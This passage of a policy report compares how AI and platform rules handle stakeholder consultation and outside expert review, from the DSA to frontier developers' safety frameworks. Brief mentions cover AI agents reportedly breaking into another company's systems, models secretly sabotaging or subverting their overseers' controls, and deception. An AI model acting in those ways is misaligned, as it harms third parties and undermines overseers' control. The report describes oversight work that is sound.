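The treaty isn't yet in force either. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and only the EU had ratified by September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Signatories must still avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. But the conference of the parties, which would interpret the treaty and monitor its implementation, can't start work yet, so no treaty body can clarify when consultation is "appropriate".

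The treaty's entry into force may change little for developers who sell in the EU. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, lists 21 signatories and reproduces the EU's declaration that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act. The Act and the Code would therefore remain the main rules for these developers. Norway has also declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

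### NIST and the Berkeley profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for organisations of any kind. It recommends consulting domain experts, users and affected communities during assessments, as necessary given the organisation's risk tolerance. An organisation that accepts more risk can therefore consult fewer people. The framework also recommends policies for collecting feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system. These people may work for the same company, so a developer could meet this recommendation by asking another department.

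*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's framework for developers of large models. Its minimum expectations include testing by people who try to make the model misbehave and limits on acceptable risk, but not NIST's heading on "robust engagement with relevant AI actors". Under another minimum step, developers should include the risks they have found when they report to and engage with regulators, users and affected communities. This step emphasizes informing these groups, which comes too late to help a developer find a risk that it has missed.

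The profile is more useful on timing. Developers should check or update the minimum steps whenever they decide whether to go ahead with a major investment or a major stage of development or deployment. For the translation feature, this could mean checking the register before paying for months of additional speech training, when the design is still easy to change in response to the interpreter's remark.

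### The Hiroshima code

In 2023 the G7 agreed on the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It recommends that developers combine their own tests with independent external testing, and that they give users and other outsiders ways to report problems after release. It does not set out a procedure for consulting affected people.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a reporting scheme for the code and publishes developers' answers. It asks whether and how developers use independent expertise to identify and evaluate risks, and how they work with stakeholders from different sectors to reduce risks, particularly systemic ones. This gives the public more to read than the Code does, since a signatory of the Code may tell only the AI Office about its consultations. But developers choose whether to take part and write the answers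 themselves, and an answer such as "We work with civil society" could describe a year of regular meetings or a single conversation.

### Human rights due diligence

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, describe due diligence as the process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for harm to human rights. Under the principles, a company assessing such harm should hold "meaningful consultation" with potentially affected groups and other relevant stakeholders, as appropriate to its size and the nature of its work.

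According to the official commentary, a company should consult affected people directly and allow for barriers such as language. If it can't, it should consider reasonable alternatives, such as consulting independent experts, human rights defenders and others from civil society. Experts are thus a fallback, whereas under the Code, expert interviews and community consultations are equal options. Under the commentary, the translation developer would need to consult patients who were willing to talk before turning to three linguistics professors.

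The commentary also calls for assessments before a new activity, before major decisions such as a product launch, when circumstances change, and periodically in between. This is close to the Code's timetable for full assessments, but the commentary makes consultation part of every assessment. Companies should also use feedback from affected people to check whether their measures work. The principles are not binding on companies, although some countries have turned parts of them into law.

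The OECD (2026) has applied the same approach to AI in its *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. According to *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (Petterson), the OECD published the guidance on 19 February 2026 to help companies follow its existing guidelines for multinational enterprises and its AI principles. The guidance covers suppliers of data and hardware, developers, and businesses that use AI. *What Companies Need to Know About the OECD's New Guidance* (Bradley, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

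Its six steps are to adopt a policy, identify harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, communicate what the company has done, and help put right any harm it has caused. OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI* stresses that companies should engage with affected people throughout. In the last three steps, for example, the translation developer might ask patients whether the reminder to doctors works and what the company owes someone who was harmed anyway. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidance calls for engagement before deployment and for grievance mechanisms, through which people can complain to the company.

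The OECD says that other AI frameworks cover stakeholder engagement and remedies less thoroughly than it does, which is a fair description of NIST's framework and the Hiroshima code. The OECD also gives a central place to workers, whom a developer could easily overlook. In the clinic example, these workers include the interpreters who may lose their jobs, and one of the interpreters made the most useful remark.

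The OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises are voluntary for companies, but they give affected people some leverage. Governments that adhere to them must maintain a national contact point, an office that receives complaints about companies. A patients' group could complain that a developer ignored the people its product affects. The office could offer mediation and publish a statement, but it couldn't fine the company or make it take part.

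### Article 27 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own human rights assessment, but it applies to organisations that use AI systems, which the Act calls deployers. Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, Article 27 will require certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. These deployers include public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A developer has no duty under Article 27 merely because someone builds a high-risk system on its model.

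Under Article 27, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system may affect, what harm the system could do, how people will supervise it, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. The deployer must update this information when it changes and report the results to a national authority. Article 27 doesn't require consultation. Recital 96 says only that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate.

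The European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act would have required deployers, except smaller businesses, to involve representatives of affected people as far as possible and to give equality bodies, consumer agencies and others six weeks to respond. The final law has only weaker wording on this, in a recital.

Even a careful consultation by a deployer may not help the developer. A benefits office might learn from claimants that a chatbot misreads their letters and report this to its national authority, but Article 27 doesn't require it to inform the company that built the underlying model. If 50 offices found the same fault, each might treat it as a local problem. The developer is in the best position to see the pattern, so it has good reason to ask deployers what they have heard.

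### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess those risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not require developers to consult affected people.

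The law's definition of catastrophic risk makes such consultation less likely. It covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the model contributes in specified ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Mistranslation in clinics would fall outside the definition even if it harmed hundreds of patients over many separate appointments. However, when California's technology department reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

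New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect to closely follow California's law. The amended act also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, but the act doesn't require them to consult affected people.

### The regimes compared

The table includes the Code and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers very large online platforms and search engines. "Binding" describes the regime as a whole, since a binding law can make consultation optional.

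| Regime | Who is consulted | At what stage | How often | Binding or voluntary | What must be disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | Affected people, especially vulnerable groups; experts | After the first risk analysis, then throughout the system's life | No fixed interval | Voluntary | Nothing; publication of findings suggested where appropriate |
| Framework Convention, Article 16 | People whose rights are at stake, experts, civil society, where appropriate | Risk assessment | Repeated as appropriate | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Each state decides; may include public reports of harm |
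| NIST framework | Experts, users, affected communities, as risk tolerance requires | Throughout | Regularly; no interval set | Voluntary | Nothing |
| Berkeley profile | Outside stakeholders, mainly as recipients of risk information | Major decisions on development or deployment | At each such decision | Voluntary | Nothing; publication of most documentation recommended |
| Hiroshima code | Independent testers and experts; stakeholders from various sectors | Before and after release | No interval for consultation | Voluntary | Answers to the OECD's questions, if the developer takes part |
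| UN Guiding Principles | Affected groups first, experts as a fallback | Before new activities and major decisions, then periodically | With each assessment | Voluntary for companies | Nothing by law; formal reports expected where risks are severe |
| OECD AI guidance | Affected people, workers, other stakeholders | All six steps, including before deployment | Ongoing | Voluntary | Nothing by law; communication is one of the steps |
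| AI Act, Article 27 | Affected groups, experts, civil society, as an option in a recital | Before a deployer first uses the system | When relevant details change | Binding on certain deployers | Results, to a national authority |
| California's SB 53 | No consultation duty; third-party assessors | Framework and release of a model | Framework reviewed yearly | Binding | Framework; risk summary and extent of third-party involvement |
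| New York's RAISE Act | No consultation duty | Framework and release of a model | No interval for consultation | Binding | Framework; incidents, to the state |
| The Code | Experts and affected people, as options; independent testers, with exceptions | Before release and during monitoring | "Frequent" dialogue, undefined | Voluntary to sign | Whether outside input informed the release decision, to the AI Office |
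| DSA | Users, affected groups, experts, civil society, as encouraged in a recital | Risk assessment and choice of safeguards | Assessment yearly and before critical new features | Binding on very large platforms and search engines | Information on any consultations, in published reports |

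## What happened when EU platform law encouraged consultation?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest precedent for the Code. Both require companies to assess the systemic risks of their own products, and both encourage them to consult outsiders without clearly requiring it. Large platforms and search engines first published their assessments in November 2024 and did so again in November 2025. Analysts who read them found many mentions of meetings with stakeholders but could hardly ever tell whether a meeting had changed anything.

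### What the DSA asks for

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of their services. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors, and physical and mental health. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks.

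A company must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and must also do one before it introduces a function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. For example, a video platform that finished its yearly assessment in August would probably have to assess an AI companion for teenagers before launching it in February.

Under Recital 90, companies should "test their assumptions with the groups most impacted by the risks" and by the safeguards. Where appropriate, they should involve representatives of users and of groups that the service may affect, as well as independent experts and civil society organisations. They should also make consultation part of their method for assessing risks, for example through surveys, focus groups and round tables. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the Commission, quotes the recital at length in its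 second annual report on systemic risks.

This encouragement is stronger than the Code's, but a recital creates no duty of its own. A company could also argue that involving outsiders wasn't "appropriate" in its case.

Article 42(4) also requires a company's published report to include information about any consultations it held to support its risk assessment and the design of its safeguards. Companies that consulted nobody have nothing to disclose, and the rest can decide how much detail to give. The public still learns more than it does under the Code.

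### The first round

In March 2025, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of civil society organisations and academics, published its *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports*. It covers Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, which the coalition chose because they are among the largest services in the EU. It compares how the companies dealt with a few risks, such as addictive design and online violence against women, and discusses platform design, the evidence behind companies' claims, and consultation. The coalition didn't score the reports against fixed criteria, so the analysis is more useful for showing that a gap exists than for measuring how common it is.

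The coalition and two allied networks have nearly 200 organisations and academic researchers as members. No company had consulted any of those organisations while assessing its risks or writing its report. The companies may have consulted others, and the coalition has an interest in its members being heard. But these organisations follow the DSA closely, and a company looking for informed critics could easily have found them.

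Members of the coalition met companies at two events held by the Global Network Initiative and the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership. They learned how the companies were approaching the new law but had little chance to discuss the risks themselves. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group found none of the participants' feedback in the reports.

Meta was fairly specific about its contact with an affected group. It wrote that it had engaged more with LGBTQ organisations, in the EU and elsewhere, on how its content policies affect users, particularly its policies on hate speech, bullying and harassment. In January 2025, weeks after the reports came out, Meta changed its hateful conduct policy, and LGBTQ groups around the world condemned the change. A company may reject advice or change its mind, but the coalition wanted Meta to show what assessment had led it to drop protections it had just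 presented as safeguards.

X cited more outside research than most platforms. One example was a seven-country study that the company's own engineers had conducted with academics when it was still called Twitter. It found that mainstream right-wing parties gained at least as much from the ranking algorithm as left-wing ones, and often much more. X's report, however, used the study to illustrate how hard it is to establish what recommendation algorithms cause. The coalition asked for the reasoning behind this interpretation.

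Google devoted the first half of its report on Search to describing its general work on social responsibility, without making clear how that work related to the DSA. TikTok came closest to connecting outside input with particular statements. It did so in one passage, which the coalition cites as an example while asking for more detail. None of the companies thoroughly explained whom it had consulted, how it had used the answers, and what had resulted.

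The coalition argues that proper consultation could have prevented many of the reports' shortcomings, and one of its examples makes this plausible. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, simulated a 13-year-old in Ireland watching videos about eating disorders on YouTube for the first time. About a third of the videos YouTube then recommended contained harmful eating disorder content. YouTube had named panels with crisis resources as a safeguard, but the researchers found them in only two of the 27 EU countries. An eating disorder charity in any of the other 25 could have told YouTube that the panels were missing there.

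Other gaps may have arisen because companies left out what they already knew. TikTok's report listed a screen-time tool as a safeguard for young users, although internal documents that emerged in a lawsuit allegedly showed that the tool had little effect on how long teenagers spent on the app. If so, TikTok already knew what a charity could have told it. In such cases, a regulator or auditor who can demand the company's data is more likely to help than consultation, which helps companies that lack information.

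### The second round

A year later, two networks of organisations, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy, compared the rounds in *From First to Second Iteration* (2026). It deals only with risks to public debate and elections, and covers LinkedIn as well as the six services in the coalition's analysis.

The two organisations had already criticised consultation in the first round. They found that it often consisted of a few workshops with many kinds of participants. Companies rarely held targeted or lasting discussions with organisations that work on elections, even when those organisations had asked to be involved.

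For the second round, they rated each company on four benchmarks, using a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong". The benchmark most relevant here covers transparency about internal governance and stakeholders. It measures whether a company documented its consultations beyond listing the events it attended, and whether readers can trace any effect of those consultations on the risks the company identified, how severe it judged them to be, or the safeguards it chose.

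| Company | Consultation in the first round | Consultation in the second round | Second-round rating for governance and stakeholder transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Contact with LGBTQ groups about content policies | Mentioned often, but not linked to identifiable changes in safeguards | Weak |
| Google | No thorough account | No visible effect on safeguards; some information about internal teams | Limited |
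| LinkedIn | Not analysed | Described comparatively well, but with little trace of its effect | Limited |
| TikTok | One passage partly links outside input to its statements | Mentioned, but without visibly broadening the analysis | Weak |
| X | Cites research, but gives no thorough account | Mentioned, but not described in enough detail | Weak |

None of the five companies was rated higher than "limited" on any of the four benchmarks. Seven ratings were "limited", 12 were "weak" and one was "very weak". According to the assessment, the companies had provided no traceable evidence that stakeholders had changed the design of a safeguard.

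These ratings call for some caution. One benchmark combines governance with consultation, so Google's "limited" rating may reflect what it disclosed about its teams. The authors didn't publish first-round scores on the same scale, so their finding of little progress is a judgement that readers can't check by comparing scores. Like the coalition, they also represent the kind of organisation that companies would consult.

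The companies themselves give a more favourable account. The European Board for Digital Services published a report that draws on assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines. Companies mentioned contact with civil society, think tanks, researchers, fact-checkers and law enforcement. This contact ranged from single consultations, briefings and question-and-answer sessions to focus groups, some with vulnerable people, and long-term partnerships. The Board doesn't say which company did what, and it warns that a company's mention of contact doesn't mean the contact was meaningful.

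Some of these meetings may well have changed what companies did. Both civil society analyses rely mainly on public reports, and a company might adopt a suggestion without recording its source. Its lawyers might even prefer a vague report. But unless a company describes what consultation changed, readers can't credit it for the change.

A platform could describe in a few lines how it responded to consultation. Platforms already rate their risks, in different ways. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) shows that in 2024 Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google used no scale. A platform with a five-level scale could write: "In May, four eating disorder charities told us that our crisis panel did not appear in their countries. We confirmed this, raised the severity of the risk from 3 to 4, and extended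 the panel to all EU countries in July. We did not adopt their proposal to stop recommending diet videos to adults." Such an entry would reveal no trade secrets, and the charities could say whether it was true.

### Has repeated publication raised standards?

One reason to be patient with weak early reports is that repeated publication could create a "virtuous loop" in which companies publish, outsiders point out what is missing, regulators turn the best criticism into clearer expectations, and the next reports improve. On this view, the law doesn't need to define good consultation at the outset because a few rounds of criticism will. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group accepted much of this reasoning, noting that people involved in the process regarded it as a "learning exercise" and offering its analysis as feedback for later rounds.

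The second round gives the argument some support. In March 2025, the coalition singled out TikTok for not explicitly acknowledging that its recommendation system could create risks. In the next round, according to *From First to Second Iteration*, TikTok described the system more clearly and acknowledged the danger of content spreading too fast. The coalition had also called X's first report "strikingly limited". The later comparison found X's new report very well structured and more open than its competitors' about some harms to public debate. These changes were in line with what critics wanted, though nobody has shown that criticism caused them.

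The improvements were mostly in how companies described risks. They still published no baseline figures or measured outcomes that would let outsiders judge whether safeguards worked, and they still attributed most risks to people who misuse a service rather than to its design. Consultation remained untraceable. The comparison describes the second round as a consolidation rather than a step in a learning process.

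This was a hard test for the argument, partly because of timing. Some of the reports the coalition analysed in March 2025 dated from 2023, so companies had moved on before outsiders could comment. Google and LinkedIn completed their next reports in August 2025, five months after the coalition's criticism. Regulators contributed only on 18 November 2025, when the Board published its first overview, too late to influence reports that companies had finished in the summer. The second round therefore mainly shows what criticism achieved without help from regulators, and one cycle is limited evidence.

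The Board's overviews might not have helped much anyway. Article 35(2) requires them to include best practices for reducing risks, but neither the first overview nor the second, which the Board adopted on 1 July 2026, identifies any. Both also state that they offer no guidance on compliance. The Board explains that the law is still at an early stage and that it plans to identify good practice later, drawing on enforcement decisions. This caution is reasonable because a premature standard could reward whatever large companies find cheapest. But *From First to Second Iteration* warns that companies may read it as permission to make small procedural changes.

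Enforcement may do more. On 28 May 2026, the Commission decided that the shopping platform Temu had failed to diligently assess the risk of illegal products. This was the first finding of non-compliance under the DSA's rules on risk assessment. The Board's short summary of the decision doesn't mention consultation, but a company that wants to avoid a similar decision now has a stronger reason to find out which risks it has missed.

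### How the regulators used outside evidence

Regulators also asked civil society for evidence and faced a similar complaint. Watolla, a researcher at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, examined the Board's first report. She found that the Board detailed which company documents it had used but said little about its evidence from civil society and academics, and rarely connected a source with a particular claim. For example, the Board added risks to public figures, and risks from disinformation during crises, to the DSA's category on public debate and security. It attributed them to "providers and CSOs" (civil society organisations) without saying which organisations had observed them or on which platforms.

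Contributors say that the Board used their work. Eurochild, a network that promotes children's rights, reports that the first overview included its insights on risks to minors. EFCSN, a European network of fact-checkers, says in *Elections, health, scams* (2026) that its evidence went into the second. But the overviews lack references, so readers can't tell which passages rest on these contributions or what the Board left out.

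The second overview partly answers Watolla's criticism. Its annex names 33 organisations that submitted evidence in March 2026 and lists further studies with their authors and dates. But the main text still quotes companies by name and page number, while usually attributing civil society's observations to "some CSOs".

The Board also says it includes risks that companies haven't identified if several independent experts from research institutions and civil society corroborate them. This requirement protects the report against isolated or mistaken claims, but it could also exclude a warning from a small group that is the first to notice a problem, such as a helpline for speakers of a single minority language. Early warnings are one of the main reasons to consult affected people, so the Board could list uncorroborated warnings separately and label them uncorroborated.

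Another of Watolla's objections, that the Board looked only at harms that had already occurred, is weaker. She quotes the Board's statement that it does not give "an overview of risks that would have materialised", which seems to mean the opposite. The Board repeats the statement in its second overview, where it has just distinguished the risk of harm from harm itself and explains that the chapter is about risks.

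### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The DSA now applies directly to a major AI developer. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to receive the designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation.

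OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so it has probably not published a DSA risk assessment of ChatGPT yet. If its first assessment takes as long to appear as some of the platforms' 2023 reports did, the public won't be able to read it until 2028, long after the regulators.

Other AI products already come under the DSA because they are part of a designated service. The European Board for Digital Services mentions generative AI features within platforms and search engines as a source of risk, including for minors. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), AlgorithmWatch is using its right to request data under the DSA to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites.

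It isn't yet clear how much of ChatGPT OpenAI must assess. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web when answering users. But people also use it without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who argued for such a designation in 2023, think the chat function could count as a "related system" that the assessment must include. They add that even a narrower assessment would have to consider how the model selects, ranks and cites information.

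The scope of the designation affects whom OpenAI should consult. If a teenager asks ChatGPT to find news about an election, the people to consult include publishers and election monitors. If she tells it that she is lonely and it replies without searching, OpenAI needs to hear from teenagers and crisis-line staff. Reading the designation as covering only search would give OpenAI a reason to leave them out, although the DSA covers risks to mental wellbeing.

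OpenAI will also have to follow both the DSA and the AI Act. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* notes that the two laws' duties don't fully match. OpenAI could hold one set of interviews and use the results for both, but it would then have to publish information about those interviews in its DSA report.

### What carries over to AI models

The platforms' experience suggests that AI developers will also mention consultation without explaining what it changed, unless someone asks. The DSA devotes a recital to consultation and requires public disclosure, yet its effect is still hard to see. The Code does less on both counts, so outside critics, who supplied most of the pressure on platforms, will have less information to use. The AI Office could make up for some of this by asking each developer who it heard from, what they said, and what it did in response.

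The DSA offers less guidance on consultation before release, because most of the published assessments concern services that millions of people already use. Charities can describe what happened to the people they support, and researchers can create test accounts and record what the service recommends. People outside the developer can use an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access. Without access, affected people can comment on older models, planned uses or a demonstration, but they can't yet report harm from the new model.

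The closest equivalent under the DSA is the extra assessment companies must do before launching a critical new function. Companies must publish these assessments too, but neither civil society analysis separately examines how companies consulted people for them. The assessments are worth studying because they would show whether a company can consult outsiders about an unannounced product without the delay or leaks that developers fear.

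AI developers share some of the platforms' problems with secrecy. Platforms told critics that more detailed reports could reveal trade secrets or help people abuse their services. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group replied that platforms could give different readers different levels of detail. For instance, a platform could give auditors the exact weight of each signal in its recommendation system and tell the public only which quarter of the range the weight falls into. An AI developer could similarly describe a planned voice feature to patients' groups in general terms, let a few representatives try it under a confidentiality agreement, and give the AI Office the full results.

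This approach has limits when the information is dangerous. If tests show that a model can help someone with a particular step in making a pathogen, the developer can't discuss that step at a public meeting or publish it. The developer can still ask the public how much risk is acceptable, but only a small group of vetted specialists can check the finding.

A platform's assessment also covers a service the company runs itself, so the company can see much of what happens on it and change it quickly. A developer whose model reaches people through other businesses has to find those people through the businesses, which platforms rarely need to do.

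## How do AI developers use outside experts when they assess severe risks?

Developers can show a few specialists dangerous findings that they can't discuss at a public meeting. They ask specialists to help describe threats, attack a model, review a risk assessment or, since autumn 2026, work inside the company for weeks or months. Some specialists now see far more than outsiders used to. But the developer usually chooses them, decides what they see, and can remove evidence from what the specialists publish.

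### What companies promise in writing

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

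Outside experts could help with two of the areas where AI companies scored lowest. Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, because they concentrate on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" without a measurable definition. An epidemiologist could help a developer replace "severe" with a number of infections, and a hospital manager could say how many days a hospital can keep running without computers.

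These scores measure companies' written commitments, so a company may consult more experts than its framework suggests. Written commitments still matter because outsiders can compare them with what the company does. That comparison is hard when a company says it "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used such language for important decisions. Better frameworks are possible, since a company that matched the highest score among the twelve on each criterion would score 54% overall.

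### Scenarios, limits and attacks on the model

Specialists can contribute earliest by helping to write threat scenarios. Suppose a developer fears that its model will help criminals attack hospitals, and its engineers plan to test how well the model finds flaws in software. A hospital's head of security might tell them that criminals already find enough flaws and more often fail later, when they try to reach the backup files unnoticed. The developer would then add that step to its scenario and test whether the model helps with it.

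An outside expert could also help to set a limit. A developer that has signed the Code defines its capability tiers in advance, so it needs this advice before it sees the model's results. If it asks afterwards, it may be tempted to look for an expert who will put the limit just above the model's score.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. Their knowledge matters because a layperson can't tell a workable answer from one that sounds confident but would fail in practice. An experienced hacker can also report near misses, such as a plan that would have worked with one correction. Red-teaming can reveal weaknesses but can't rule out others, so a developer learns little from a clean result if the team had only a few days.

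Members of a standing council that meets every quarter can ask what happened to their earlier advice, which a specialist hired for a single test can't do. The Code permits such councils, and OpenAI already has a related body, the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board, which will receive the full findings of at least one group of outside evaluators. The committee oversees the company, so it has more authority than a panel of advisers would.

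### How a panel turns judgement into a number

Experts often disagree about how likely a severe harm is, so a developer that asks only one of them gets one person's guess. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect several estimates and combine them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a large Delphi study of AI risks in general. A developer judging one unreleased model would probably use a much smaller panel whose members can see confidential test results.

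In the hospital example, the developer selects five experts who know different parts of the problem and asks them to disclose any financial interest in the company. It then asks each expert separately how likely it is that, within a year of release, criminals will use the model to shut down a hospital network for at least a week. Asking them separately prevents the most senior or most talkative expert from determining everyone's estimate.

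The developer next circulates the estimates and the reasons without names. The figures below are invented to show the procedure.

| Expert | First estimate | Main reason | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital head of security | 20% | Many hospitals run old software | 10% |
| Cybercrime investigator | 5% | Gangs quickly adopt anything that saves them time | 4% |
| University researcher | 2% | The model failed the later steps in tests | 2% |
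| Insurance analyst | 1% | Week-long shutdowns are rare | 1% |
| Professional intruder whom companies hire to test their defences | 0.5% | Criminals have other good tools | 1% |

When the panel discusses the reasons, it learns that the head of security counted attacks that would have happened without the model, which the others had left out. The developer rewrites the question to cover only attacks that would not have succeeded without the model, and everyone answers again. The highest estimate was 40 times the lowest in the first round and is 10 times the lowest in the second, so part of the original disagreement came from different readings of the question.

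The developer still has to combine the experts' revised estimates, and its choice of method can determine the outcome. The median is 2%. The ordinary average is 3.6%, because the one high estimate raises it. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five estimates, is about 2.4%. If the developer has said it will accept a risk of up to 3%, the model passes under the median and the geometric mean but fails under the ordinary average. The developer should therefore choose the method before it collects any estimates.

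The developer should also report the range of the experts' estimates. A decision-maker who reads only "2%" won't know that the person who runs a hospital's defences thinks the risk is five times as high. Agreement doesn't show that a panel is right, because its members can share a mistake. A developer that recruits only optimists will get a low figure whatever method it uses.

### Outside review of a risk report

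Outside reviewers examine a developer's reasoning after the developer has drafted its case. Anthropic has used METR for this since a 2025 pilot, in which METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, meaning the risk that the model would secretly work against the people in charge of it.

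For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the danger of AI taking over AI research, the evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Reviewers with this access can also judge whether the redactions are justified. In the sabotage review, METR (2026) considered how much Anthropic had redacted and whether the company's stated reasons were convincing. The public can't check this, so the reviewer's opinion is the best available substitute, though its reliability depends on the reviewer.

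Anthropic also consults specialists on particular chapters of its risk reports. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report.

METR published its sabotage review on 12 March, a month after the version of the report it examined, when the model was already in use. Criticism at that stage can improve the next assessment or lead the company to restrict the model, but it comes too late to inform the launch. A developer that wants help with the launch decision has to share the draft earlier and give reviewers time to respond.

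### Government institutes

A government institute has its own budget and staff, so a developer has less influence over it than over a reviewer the developer selects. In an early account of its approach, AISI, the UK government's institute for AI security, said it would test in several cases, including when a model surpasses the best earlier models, when a released system changes significantly, such as by adding web search, and when outside advances let people get more out of an existing model. In the last case, the risk may rise although the developer has changed nothing, and the developer may be slow to notice.

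In the United States, a recent proposal would require developers to submit models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research organisation, noted that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI could keep up. The institute also questioned the plan to build a market of private assessors from nothing, because with roughly five leading developers, government staff might do the work faster and more independently.

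### Experts who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators much deeper access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made placing evaluators inside the company the first step of a plan to slow AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and many people doubted that developers could supervise their own systems.

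Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Google, Meta and xAI signed it too.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR, an independent evaluator, had begun work with "employee-like access". The six team members have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, but withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. According to Clubic, the company fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with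 Anthropic on something else.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level, where SecureBio is now, investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, although the company can redact some of it. METR is at the highest level and has similar publication rights but much wider access.

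OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

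The fourth organisation, Transluce, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce has access to a few models and selected tests. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

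The table brings these arrangements together with the general commitments of five other developers.

| Developer | Outside experts | Subject | Stage | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, as reviewer | Sabotage; AI that takes over AI research | After a risk report | Done; reviews published |
| Anthropic | METR, inside the company | Risk levels, incidents, company practices | Not tied to one release | Under way |
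| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons | After the August risk report | Under way in October |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model behaviour; attacks on models | Development and use | Announced; at an early stage |
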